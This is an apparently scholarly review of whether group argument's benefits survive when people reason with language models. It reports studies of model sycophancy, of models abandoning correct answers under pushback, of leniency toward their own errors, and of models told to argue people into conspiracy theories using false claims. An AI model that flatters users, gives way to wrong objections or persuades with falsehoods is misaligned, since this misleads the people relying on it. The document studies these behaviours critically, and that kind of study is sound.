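Some qualities in a speaker make people less suspicious, with good reason. Someone who talks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it, because fluency is hard otherwise. Someone warm and attentive is giving time and attention they could use elsewhere. Someone with nothing to gain has less reason to mislead. Maynard argues that these qualities are informative in people because they take effort or sacrifice.

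A language model has the same qualities and isn't faking them. Its text is fluent, its training has made it helpful, and it has no commission to earn or election to win. But showing these qualities takes it almost no effort, and it writes a false answer as smoothly as a true one. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the model does have them, but people can't infer from them what they could infer about a human speaker. People notice nothing suspicious and accept the answer by default. He compares this to a healthy immune system that misses a new germ because it has no template for recognising it.

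People already discount many claims that take little effort to make, such as advertising. Maynard answers that they do so because they can see that the claims took little effort and that the advertiser wants to sell them something. A model's answer looks as though it took knowledge and effort. It also responds to the user's own question and usually has no visible motive behind it, although the company that runs the model may have one.

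He describes four ways in which models might get past people's vigilance:

- People tend to believe statements that are easy to process, sometimes even when they know better. A model's text is easy to read whether or not it is accurate.
- A model seems both warm and competent, as a trustworthy expert would. But a human expert has something at stake, has earned trust over time, and admits where her knowledge ends, like a doctor who sends a patient to a cardiologist.
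- People can hand over the job of evaluation. Someone who asks a model whether an argument is any good may stop judging it for himself.
- Developers train models to give answers that people like, which encourages sycophancy. People look out for deliberate flattery, but a model's flattery comes from its training and may lack the usual signs.

Leaving evaluation to the model would damage the division of cognitive labour most directly, because a group gains little from one-sided arguments that nobody tests. Maynard thinks the danger would remain even if models were perfectly accurate, since people who lost the habit of checking might also fail to check less reliable sources.

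Mishra's *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) applies the idea to a model that backs down. He showed Anthropic's model Claude an altered version of the well-known optical illusion in which two equal circles appear to differ in size. In his version, one circle really was bigger, and Claude correctly said so. But when he asked whether it was sure and suggested this was the familiar illusion, Claude apologised and switched to the wrong answer.

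That matters for the feedback loop Mercier and Landemore describe. When Tom agrees that the E card matters, Nadia learns that her argument has convinced somebody who was inclined to resist it. If a model backs down whenever she objects, she learns nothing about her argument from its agreement, and she may leave more confident without good reason.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that false health claims written by AI may not trigger the checks people evolved for judging human speakers, and may also get past their checks on content by imitating scientific writing. Hewitt, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could damage a whole society's ability to form accurate beliefs through manipulation, feedback loops, and people leaving their thinking to machines.

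Maynard and Mercier disagree less than they seem to. In Mercier's account, people by default reject claims that clash with their beliefs, while in Maynard's they accept claims by default when nothing prompts doubt. If both are right, a model will have the most trouble persuading people who disagree with it, and the least trouble persuading people who have no opinion or like its conclusion.

The argument is also stronger for fluency than for disinterest. A model's fluency is weak evidence that its answer is right. But if a speaker truly has no motive to deceive, listeners have reason to worry less about deception, even though the speaker may still be mistaken.

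Maynard expects people to stay more vigilant when they know a decision is important, when someone has warned them about the model, or when they get clear feedback on its mistakes. Expertise and other sources to compare should also help. A good discussion provides some of this protection, because members who disagree give each other alternatives to compare with the model's answer. His argument is therefore more worrying for a person using a model alone than for a group that debates its answer, unless every member has consulted the same model.

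Maynard also leaves open whether the problem will last. People learned to be sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn to judge language models too. But they would need reliable cues to a model's mistakes, and some reactions, such as trusting fluent text, may be hard to unlearn. He speculates that clever, educated users could be more vulnerable, because they use models more, trust themselves to notice errors, and are good at finding reasons for beliefs they have picked up. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly.

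### The benefit depends on the model's role

People can also use the argumentative theory to decide which jobs to give a model and which to keep for themselves. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) do this in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*. They propose that people use a model to prepare for a discussion, in three steps. Sarah and Martin, the couple choosing between flats in Soho and Brooklyn, can serve as an example.

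Sarah and Martin each begin by thinking without the model. Martin writes down his own reasons for preferring Brooklyn. Confirmation bias is useful here, and he will be keener to defend reasons he thought of himself. De Jong and colleagues also want to stop people from converging too early. If Sarah and Martin both started by asking a model what to look for in a flat, they might get much the same list.

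The model then helps Martin strengthen his case. It can organise his reasons, word them more clearly and find supporting facts, such as travel times, but it should not change his position. De Jong and colleagues even recommend a little sycophancy at this stage, so that he cares more about defending his view. They think groups easily dismiss a badly expressed idea, whatever its merits, and examine a well-expressed one more closely.

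Before Martin talks to Sarah, the model challenges him with probing questions or common objections, or by playing an opponent, but it doesn't decide who is right. Preparing for every objection Sarah might raise would normally be too much work, but a model can list a dozen in seconds, so Martin has less reason to be lazy.

De Jong and colleagues are happy for a model to help during the discussion by organising arguments or pointing out disagreements, but they think it makes a poor opponent. It has no goals, beliefs or social stakes of its own, so its arguments can feel artificial, and people may not bother to engage with them. People may also treat the model as an authority and accept its answers even when the answers are wrong.

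People take the model too lightly in one of these problems and too seriously in the other. Both could occur, with different people or on different questions, but they would need different remedies. A good challenger doesn't have to believe what she argues, as barristers show. But a barrister has a reputation to lose, and Mercier thinks people's trust depends on somebody having one at risk. If Martin presents an argument that a model helped him write, he vouches for it, but nobody in the room vouches for an argument the model makes on its own.

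The flattery is probably the riskiest part of the plan. A group benefits only if good arguments can change its members' minds, and Martin may be less likely to change his after a model has polished his case, praised it and rehearsed his answers with him. The rehearsal might instead show him where his case is weak. De Jong and colleagues propose the method but don't test it.

### Reasonable parrots and joint inquiry

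Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, want models to challenge people from the start. The title refers to "stochastic parrots", a critical nickname for language models that implies they repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them. In April 2025, Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT, as a child might, how to convince parents to buy a new smartphone. It gave a strategy that included finding the right moment, and offered to help write a speech. When they asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it listed considerations such as the child's maturity and the family's finances.

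Musi and colleagues object that the strategy did nothing to improve the child's thinking. ChatGPT didn't question the child's position, ask why the child wanted the phone, raise counterarguments or leave room for a different conclusion. A "reasonable parrot" would offer arguments that fit the situation (the principle of relevance), give evidence for its claims (responsibility) and keep the conversation open (freedom). It wouldn't need to reason flawlessly, since its purpose is to improve the user's reasoning.

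Musi and colleagues instructed a model to play four characters who talk with the user and each other. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting assumptions, the Cynical parrot attacks the user's arguments, the Eclectic parrot suggests other perspectives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. They tried the instructions on three models, giving each the smartphone question and then the explanation that all the child's friends had new phones. In one conversation, the Cynical parrot asked whether wanting to fit in was really the best argument to use on the parents. Llama 3.1 used only two of the four parrots. These conversations illustrate the design, but they don't show that it improves anyone's reasoning.

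ChatGPT's strategy for the child was not such a bad answer by the standards of de Jong and colleagues. One-sided help can be useful to someone who has already formed a view and is about to defend it, and the child's parents are well placed to test the result. The argumentative theory supports such help when the user will go on to discuss the matter with someone who disagrees. Otherwise the parrots make more sense, because they may be the only opposition the user meets.

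*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes replacing adversarial debate with joint inquiry, in which a person and a model build arguments together. Either can attack any argument, including their own, which participants in a formal persuasion dialogue can't do.

They would guide the model with lists of critical questions for common types of argument. The list for arguments that an action will achieve a goal has sixteen questions, including whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would harm some other value. In one of their examples, a user wants to ban abortion because she believes all humans have a right to life. The model could ask whether she supports the death penalty. If she does, she has contradicted herself and needs to refine her principle, but the model doesn't push her towards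 a particular conclusion.

In an inquiry, people have to find fault with their own arguments. The argumentative theory predicts that they will do this badly, so the model would probably have to find most of the faults.

### Where the answers disagree

Each answer relies on assumptions about the model, its users and the group as a whole. Four questions separate them.

| Question | The benefit carries over | The benefit breaks down | It depends on the role |
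|---|---|---|---|
| Do models argue for a side? | They can, and they give it up only for a better argument. | They drift towards what the user already thinks. | They do it well enough for a rehearsal, but make poor opponents in the discussion. |
| Do people judge a model's arguments on their merits? | Mostly. Weak arguments fail even when they are well written. | Often not. Fluent, agreeable text gets past their checks. | More so when they have formed their own view first and other people will test the result. |
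| Does disagreement survive? | Yes, if the people and models involved are varied enough. | It shrinks as people leave their judgements to similar systems. | Yes, if people think alone before they consult a model. |
| What happens in real groups? | A model helps much as a dissenting member would. | The group grows more confident without becoming more accurate. | Preparation helps more than a model that argues in the meeting. |

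A model might give a balanced survey of the arguments instead of arguing for one side. This isn't sycophancy, and it isn't necessarily a loss, because a model that could examine every option impartially, quickly and well might make the division of labour less necessary. The group would still need members who could tell whether the survey was sound.

Mercier expects good arguments to persuade people and Maynard expects fluent ones to, so evidence that models are persuasive doesn't settle whether people judge their arguments on merit. A useful experiment has to separate quality from fluency, or compare how persuasive a model is when it argues for true and false conclusions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) takes the second approach and tests whether models are as good at misleading people as at correcting them. If people respond mainly to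 the strength of arguments, models should usually be more persuasive when they argue for the truth, because they have better evidence to use.

Disagreement could disappear even if everyone judged arguments perfectly. Suppose ten people ask the same model for advice and each receives the same sensible argument. They may all be right to find it convincing, but they will arrive at the meeting with one argument between them instead of ten. An experiment that studies people one at a time would miss this loss.

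Real groups could also do better or worse than experiments on individuals suggest. One sceptical member might catch a mistake that fooled everyone else, or several members who all relied on the same model might take their agreement as confirmation. The most informative experiments therefore compare groups that use a model with similar groups that don't. If researchers compared them with people working alone, they could credit the model with an improvement that discussion would have produced anyway.

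## Does a language model argue for a side?

Confirmation bias helps a group only if its members defend different views and give them up when somebody offers a better argument. A language model may instead take its user's side, which leaves the user without an opponent, or give its own view and then drop it as soon as anyone objects. Researchers have observed models doing both, but they have also found that an agreeable model can still change its user's mind.

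### Why models side with their users

Sycophancy comes largely from training models on human approval. Once a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

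People who rate answers tend to favour agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones in a significant share of cases. The reward model receives the raters' choices without their reasons, so it learns to score agreement as if it were quality. Training the language model for a high score then makes it more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this process and notes that earlier evidence for it was mostly observational and did not separate the possible causes.

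*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that collecting more comparisons can't solve the problem, because raters who must pick one of two answers can't record why they preferred it. That may be true, but developers can also change how they train models on the comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training rule that stops a model from agreeing with users more after this stage than before.

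A language model can argue for one side much as a biased person would, but it often takes that side from its user. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) concludes that models are less sycophantic when they reason before answering, but that the reasoning can hide the sycophancy that remains. In their written reasoning, models sometimes listed only the advantages of the favoured option, called its costs "manageable" without explaining why, or invented fears about the alternative.

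### How agreeable models are

Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several measures, including whether a model agrees with false statements, endorses what a user did in a personal conflict, supports the user's political views, or accepts the way the user frames a request for advice.

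*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews two studies from 2025 that used questions with right answers. Wang and colleagues added a wrong opinion to each question, such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and the worst family did so 95.1% of the time. Fanous and colleagues disagreed with models about medical and mathematical questions, and in 14.7% of cases the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

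Personal advice has no answer key, so *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used human responses as the standard. On open-ended requests for advice, models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than people did. On posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where human readers had not.

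### A second advocate for the same side

Suppose Sarah, who wants the flat in Soho, asks a sycophantic model for advice before she talks to Martin. The model adds to her one-sided list of reasons for Soho. If Martin does the same for Brooklyn, each side still has a case. But neither model has tested those reasons, so Sarah and Martin still have to do all the criticism themselves, and by then they may both be harder to persuade. If Sarah is deciding alone, or if Martin also prefers Soho, nobody argues for Brooklyn.

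Batista and Griffiths show that such a model can mislead even a perfectly rational user who has no confirmation bias. Call the user's possible explanations *h* and her first piece of evidence *d₀*. When the model gives her a new example, *d₁*, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

This is correct if *d₁* is a fair sample of the world. But a sycophantic model first learns which explanation the user favours and then picks an example to fit it. Averaged over many such users, the probability of each explanation is exactly the same after the exchange as before. If 70 in 100 users started with one explanation and 30 with another, about 70 would still hold the first and about 30 the second. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit her own explanation and becomes surer of it.

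Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with the number puzzle that starts from 2, 4, 6. The hidden rule this time was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot supplied the triples after the first round. One version picked triples that fitted the participant's guess, another picked triples that did not fit it, and a third took them from a random list of even numbers. The default version had no instructions about which triples to choose, and an "agreeable" version was told to praise the participant's thinking.

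| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Triples that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not given in the text |
| Triples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm every guess. People who used the default chatbot became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. People given random triples became less confident, which was mostly justified, since about 70% of them also failed.

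The argumentative theory does less well at explaining why the chatbot that contradicted people's guesses was not clearly better than the one that confirmed them. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could be chance. Contradiction reduced overconfidence much more than it helped people find the rule, perhaps because a triple can refute one guess but still fit a similar one. For example, 2, 8, 14 shows that the numbers needn't go up by two, but it still fits "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong. An opponent who only tries to refute a person's guess may be less useful than evidence chosen without regard to that guess.

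### When an agreeable model still changes minds

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty. One decision was how much of $3 to send to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount sent. Participants first said whether they were leaning towards sending little or a lot, then either decided straight away or chatted with a model for about three minutes before deciding.

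The model was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more likely to agree than disagree in all thirty tasks. Yet after chatting with it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided without the model. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom predicted that the two sides would move further apart.

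The researchers think users learned something from the chats and discounted some of the flattery. On tasks with a right answer, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Opposing sides moved closer together when the model mentioned more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. Maynard feared that people would miss a model's routine flattery, but these results suggest that many notice it.

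Discounting has limits, however. Another version of the chatbot, instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning, weakened the convergence, although the two sides still did not end up significantly further apart than people who had decided without a model. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users adjust for the flattery they are used to and are more easily swayed by a model that flatters them more. When they sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, those models were on average about as sycophantic as their standard chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

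The other experiments on certainty fit this distinction reasonably well. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models did not have this effect on political attitudes in that study, but models instructed to be sycophantic sometimes did.

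The model had a different job in the number puzzle than in the thirty decisions, which helps explain why the results seem to conflict. In the puzzle, it chose all the new evidence, and the default version chose evidence that taught people very little. In the decisions, it could also draw on relevant facts, and it raised many points against the user's view. An ordinary chatbot therefore favors the user's side but also supplies some of the arguments an opponent would make. It doubles a user's bias only when it leaves out the other side almost entirely. People became more confident in both experiments, but they had some reason to be more confident only in the thirty decisions.

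### Giving way to good and bad objections

A good opponent must also give in when it is wrong. But many sycophancy tests count only how often a model abandons a right answer, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, avoid this by challenging models both when they are right and when they are wrong. They first asked seven models each question several times and kept the questions a model answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user might simply insist, claim expertise, repeat the demand or cite a source the model could not look up.

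They score each model with a measure from signal detection theory called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*H* is how often the model gives way when the user is right, *F* is how often it does so when the user is wrong, and *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases, whether 80% or 10% of the time, scores zero. A model that gives way 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% of the time when the user is wrong scores about 1.7.

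Only the two GPT-6 models in the test were good at telling a correct user from an incorrect one. Citing a source made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and four of them became worse at telling correct users from incorrect ones. Stronger wording made little difference. Basta and colleagues also instructed models to change an answer only if rechecking or verifiable evidence supported the change. This mostly changed how often the models gave way, and it made only one of them better at telling when the user was correct.

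A model may score high because it was less sure of its wrong answers from the start and so gave them up more readily, not because it recognised the better argument. A low score is a problem for a group, because the model's agreement is then weak evidence that the other members are right. Being able to recognise bad advice isn't enough either. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that models that could tell good advice from bad still followed the bad advice.

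### Do models judge their own arguments more gently?

If models share people's selective laziness, several of them might correct one another even if none can correct itself.

Models do seem to stick to their own answers when nobody objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model changed its answer less often when it could see an earlier answer, but only if that earlier answer appeared to be its own. When the researchers said that another model had given the earlier answer, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier one visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is no real difference.

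In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The simplest error was that 1 + 1 = 3. Many models corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own reply, so they did not lack the knowledge to correct it.

Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot. It is the percentage by which a model's correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average for 14 openly available models was 64.5%.

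This looks like selective laziness, but it seems to have a different cause. Trouche and colleagues think people are selectively lazy mostly because they agree with the conclusion. Tsui traces the models' blind spot to training on polished, error-free answers. In the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

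Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about these models. It also comes from planted errors. Tsui separately collected mistakes that models had made naturally and failed to correct. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to catch most of the rest, whether the mistakes were presented as their own or as someone else's. If so, a second copy of the same model would add little, but a model with different knowledge might help.

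Reasoning doesn't remove every kind of leniency. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that reasoning models rate their own work more favourably than the same work when it doesn't appear to be theirs. Correcting a mistake while working on a problem and grading the finished answer may be separate skills. The argumentative theory requires group members to grade each other's arguments fairly, and a model that is lenient towards its own work won't necessarily do that.

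### Debates between models

Pecher tested the theory directly by having models debate. In the main experiment, which Pecher ran three times, four models of very different sizes debated 100 multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The models' scores rose overall and moved closer together. The scores barely changed when each model revised its answers alone. When Pecher replaced the criticism with irrelevant text, the larger models hardly changed and the smaller ones got worse. The improvement therefore depended on criticism of the answers the models had given, and extra rounds or reading alone did not produce it.

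One question was when you should watch out for vampires. A mid-sized model chose "during the full moon". All three critics objected that folklore links vampires to night or darkness. Two of them also favoured the answer that vampires aren't real, but the third, the smallest model, called that answer misleading. The mid-sized model still switched to the correct answer, that vampires aren't real, instead of just adopting the critics' shared point about night-time.

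Groups of four identical models did not improve, whether the models were small, medium or large, and the small and medium groups tended to get slightly worse. Pecher takes this as his strongest evidence that debate needs varied members. But the mixed group included one model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and another with 675 billion, so the weaker members may have improved because a stronger one gave the right answers.

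Another of his experiments helps to separate these explanations. He grouped different models of similar size. Groups of small models got worse, groups of medium-sized models improved modestly, and some large models improved more. Variety therefore seems to help when at least one member of the group has enough knowledge, but it doesn't make up for a general lack of it.

Pecher looked for the asymmetry between production and evaluation by picking ten questions at random and coding the models' arguments by hand. He compared how many were correct in debate and when the same models revised alone. In the text, he reports 18 more correct cases in debate, but the differences in his table add up to 16. Two of those come from the initial answers, before the debate began, so the debate rounds account for 14 out of a possible 160.

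| Model | Extra correct arguments over four debate rounds, compared with revising alone |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large (675 billion parameters) | −7 |
| Nemotron Nano3 (30 billion) | +7 |
| Qwen3 Coder (30 billion) | +10 |
| Ministral3 (3 billion) | +4 |

The correction makes a weak effect slightly weaker. Three models did better in debate and the largest did worse. Pecher suggests that the largest model had no stronger critic to learn from, which would explain why it failed to improve but not why it got worse. It may have got worse because, as he notes from the transcripts, majorities that agreed on a wrong answer sometimes led members who had been right to adopt it. With ten questions and no significance tests, chance is also a serious possibility.

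The comparison also doesn't measure selective laziness very well. Unlike the people in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, Pecher's models saw different arguments in the two conditions, so the better results may come from the extra information in the criticism. He also told the critics to point out any hallucinations or inaccuracies in the other models' answers. That instruction may explain any strictness, and we can't tell how the critics would have treated other models' arguments without it.

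He found some sign that valid criticism worked better than invalid criticism. I calculate from his figures that models answered correctly about 90% of the time after valid criticism and about 53% after invalid criticism. But easy questions could produce the same pattern, because the critics and the model they criticised would all tend to know the answer.

Even so, the results support a modest version of Pecher's claim. Models can correct one another when they have different knowledge, but copies of one model mostly can't. Wald and Smith would expect independent checkers who make different mistakes to correct one another, whether or not any of them argues for a side.

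### Replaying human groups with models

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether models keep a side they are given. He took 100 of the DeliData conversations, in which online groups discussed the four-card puzzle, and replaced every participant with a model. Each model started with the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion. In the main version, Shao instructed each model to defend that answer and reminded it of the answer at the start of every turn.

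Shao ran the discussions with the same DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and reasoning. The fairest comparison with people uses the 45 groups in which every human participant had posted a message. In those groups, all the human members finished with the same answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the models in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Across all the groups, models ended with their starting answer in only 34.6% of cases in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode.

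Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the results, but the one he had planned in advance showed a larger gap. Another comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gap as the 45 groups. The models also agreed just as often when he made every discussion run to its full length.

A debater can reasonably abandon an assigned answer because of a better argument. Most people start the card task with a wrong answer, so a good debater in their place should often change it. Shao therefore separated agreement on the right cards from agreement on the wrong ones. He also ran a version of the puzzle with words such as "maple" and "lantern" instead of letters and numbers, so that models couldn't rely on having seen the famous answer.

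| Share of all 100 groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

The human figures are low partly because they include people who never spoke and whose last recorded answer may have been outdated. The change is most striking in the reasoning mode, which usually agreed on the right answer to the original puzzle and agreed just as readily on a wrong answer to the reworded one.

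In another test on the original puzzle, Shao kept the models from seeing one another's messages. The share of chat-mode groups that reached agreement fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so the models had mostly reached agreement by talking. Talking roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, from 26.3% to 55.0%, but it also raised the share that agreed on a wrong one from 4.7% to 32.0%. The chat models responded to one another but did not reliably tell good arguments from bad.

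When models in reasoning mode couldn't see one another's messages, 91.0% of groups still agreed, always on the right answer. These models seem to have solved the puzzle on their own and ignored the answers they were supposed to defend. Since most groups didn't need to argue to reach agreement, we can't learn much about argument from their discussions. Shao didn't hide messages on the reworded puzzle, so it's unclear whether the models there persuaded one another of the wrong answer or each reached it separately.

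Telling the chat models to defend their starting answers only reduced full agreement from 98.7% of groups to 81.7%, and reminding them of those answers on every turn did not reduce it further. The models hardly ever stayed silent, while about a fifth of the people did. Every model's answer was therefore open to challenge in almost every round, which may have made agreement more likely.

Models sometimes hold firmly to the views they are assigned. In a small test based on a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, models held their opinions more stubbornly than the students had. The test covered only five groups and 20 people, but it suggests that a model may keep an assigned side when no answer is clearly right and drop it when the model is confident of the answer. If so, a group could use a model to argue an unpopular position on a policy, but should not count on it to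 defend a wrong answer to a logic problem long enough that others have to explain the error.

### What would settle the point

A version of Trouche and colleagues' trick would test models for selective laziness more directly. Researchers could ask a model for an argument, then show it the same argument later as its own, as the user's or as another model's. They would need both good and bad arguments, because a model that was simply harsher on every argument from others would not help a group. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) already uses part of this method. In one condition, researchers calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred a response they had rejected. In another, they described the choice correctly but pressed the model to reconsider it. Comparing the two conditions helps to distinguish a failure to notice the switch from a tendency to please the user.

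A better debate experiment would vary the mix of models while keeping their average ability the same. It would also give some critics neutral instructions and tell others to find faults. If varied groups still improved more under neutral instructions, Pecher's account would be much stronger. If the improvement came only from having one strong member, shared knowledge would explain it, and the argumentative theory would add little.

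Researchers should rerun Shao's replay with new problems whose answers can't have been in the models' training data, and with views that the models reached themselves. They could then insert a valid objection into some discussions and an equally fluent but invalid one into others, and score the models' responses with Basta and colleagues' measure. People should face the same objections, because they too sometimes give way to bad arguments, and the theory requires only that good arguments have a clear advantage. A model that kept its view after the invalid objection but dropped it after the valid one would be arguing for a side in the sense that matters to a group.

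## Do people judge a model's arguments on their merits?

A model can persuade someone who is thinking critically. If a model points out to Sarah that the Soho flat has no lift, and she changes her mind because she has a bad knee, her epistemic vigilance has worked as it should. To learn whether people judge a model's arguments well, researchers have to test whether bad arguments persuade people less than good ones do.

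A listener can often work out by thinking whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion, but she usually has to look something up to learn whether the reasons are true. When Barbara says that Steve has been going to New York a lot, Andy can judge for himself whether the trips suggest that he has a girlfriend, but he has to take her word that Steve made them. The experiments on models suggest that people notice bad logic much more easily than false facts.

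### Reasons that make no sense

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) varied the reasons a model gave for the same advice. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. In the third experiment, 663 people said what the person in a dilemma should do, used a chatbot, then read its advice on the dilemma and answered again.

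The chatbot always recommended the selfish option. One group read ordinary reasons for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the higher price.

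The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and adding ordinary reasons did not make it more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, follow it without weighing the reasons. They cite a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a justification did not make a model's recommendation more persuasive either.

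This looks a lot like the acceptance by default that Maynard describes. But the ordinary reasons may not have been very good. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the unselfish advice. We shouldn't expect reasons that people find weak to add much to a recommendation. The absurd reasons were also an easy test. Group members need to catch arguments that sound sensible but are wrong, and this experiment didn't include any.

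*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. An AI system gave people honest or deceptive verdicts on whether information was true, with or without an explanation. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that among 1,192 people, deceptive verdicts were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

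People found an explanation less credible when its conclusion didn't follow from its reasons, which made the deception less effective. So they were checking the logic. But a deceptive explanation can still be logical if it relies on made-up facts. Cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first intuition, as the bat-and-ball puzzle requires, did not necessarily protect people from being deceived.

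### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories make a good test because most of them are false, so researchers can compare how well a model argues for truth and for falsehood. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) first tested whether a model could argue people out of these beliefs. Short conversations with the model reduced belief by about 20% on average, and Landes and colleagues note that the drop had not significantly faded two months later. This is evidence against the view, held by many psychologists, that facts can do little to change the minds of people who, at some level, want to believe.

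"Evidence matters much more than we thought it did," Pennycook said in an article from MIT's Sloan business school. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, cites later work attributing the effect mainly to the facts the model supplied. This supports Mercier's view that strong arguments can overturn beliefs people care about. But the model was arguing for the truth, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that lied would have been just as persuasive.

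Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (earlier titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, then rated it again after talking to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

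| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not given in the text |

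When models were free to lie, arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage in changing average belief. GPT-4o without safeguards was about as persuasive arguing for the theories as against them, although 26.5% of its main factual claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those against. People rated its arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for those against. Costello and colleagues suggest that when the model defended a theory the participant already found half plausible, it seemed more agreeable and told them more they hadn't heard before.

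GPT-5.2 is the exception in the table because it argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it.

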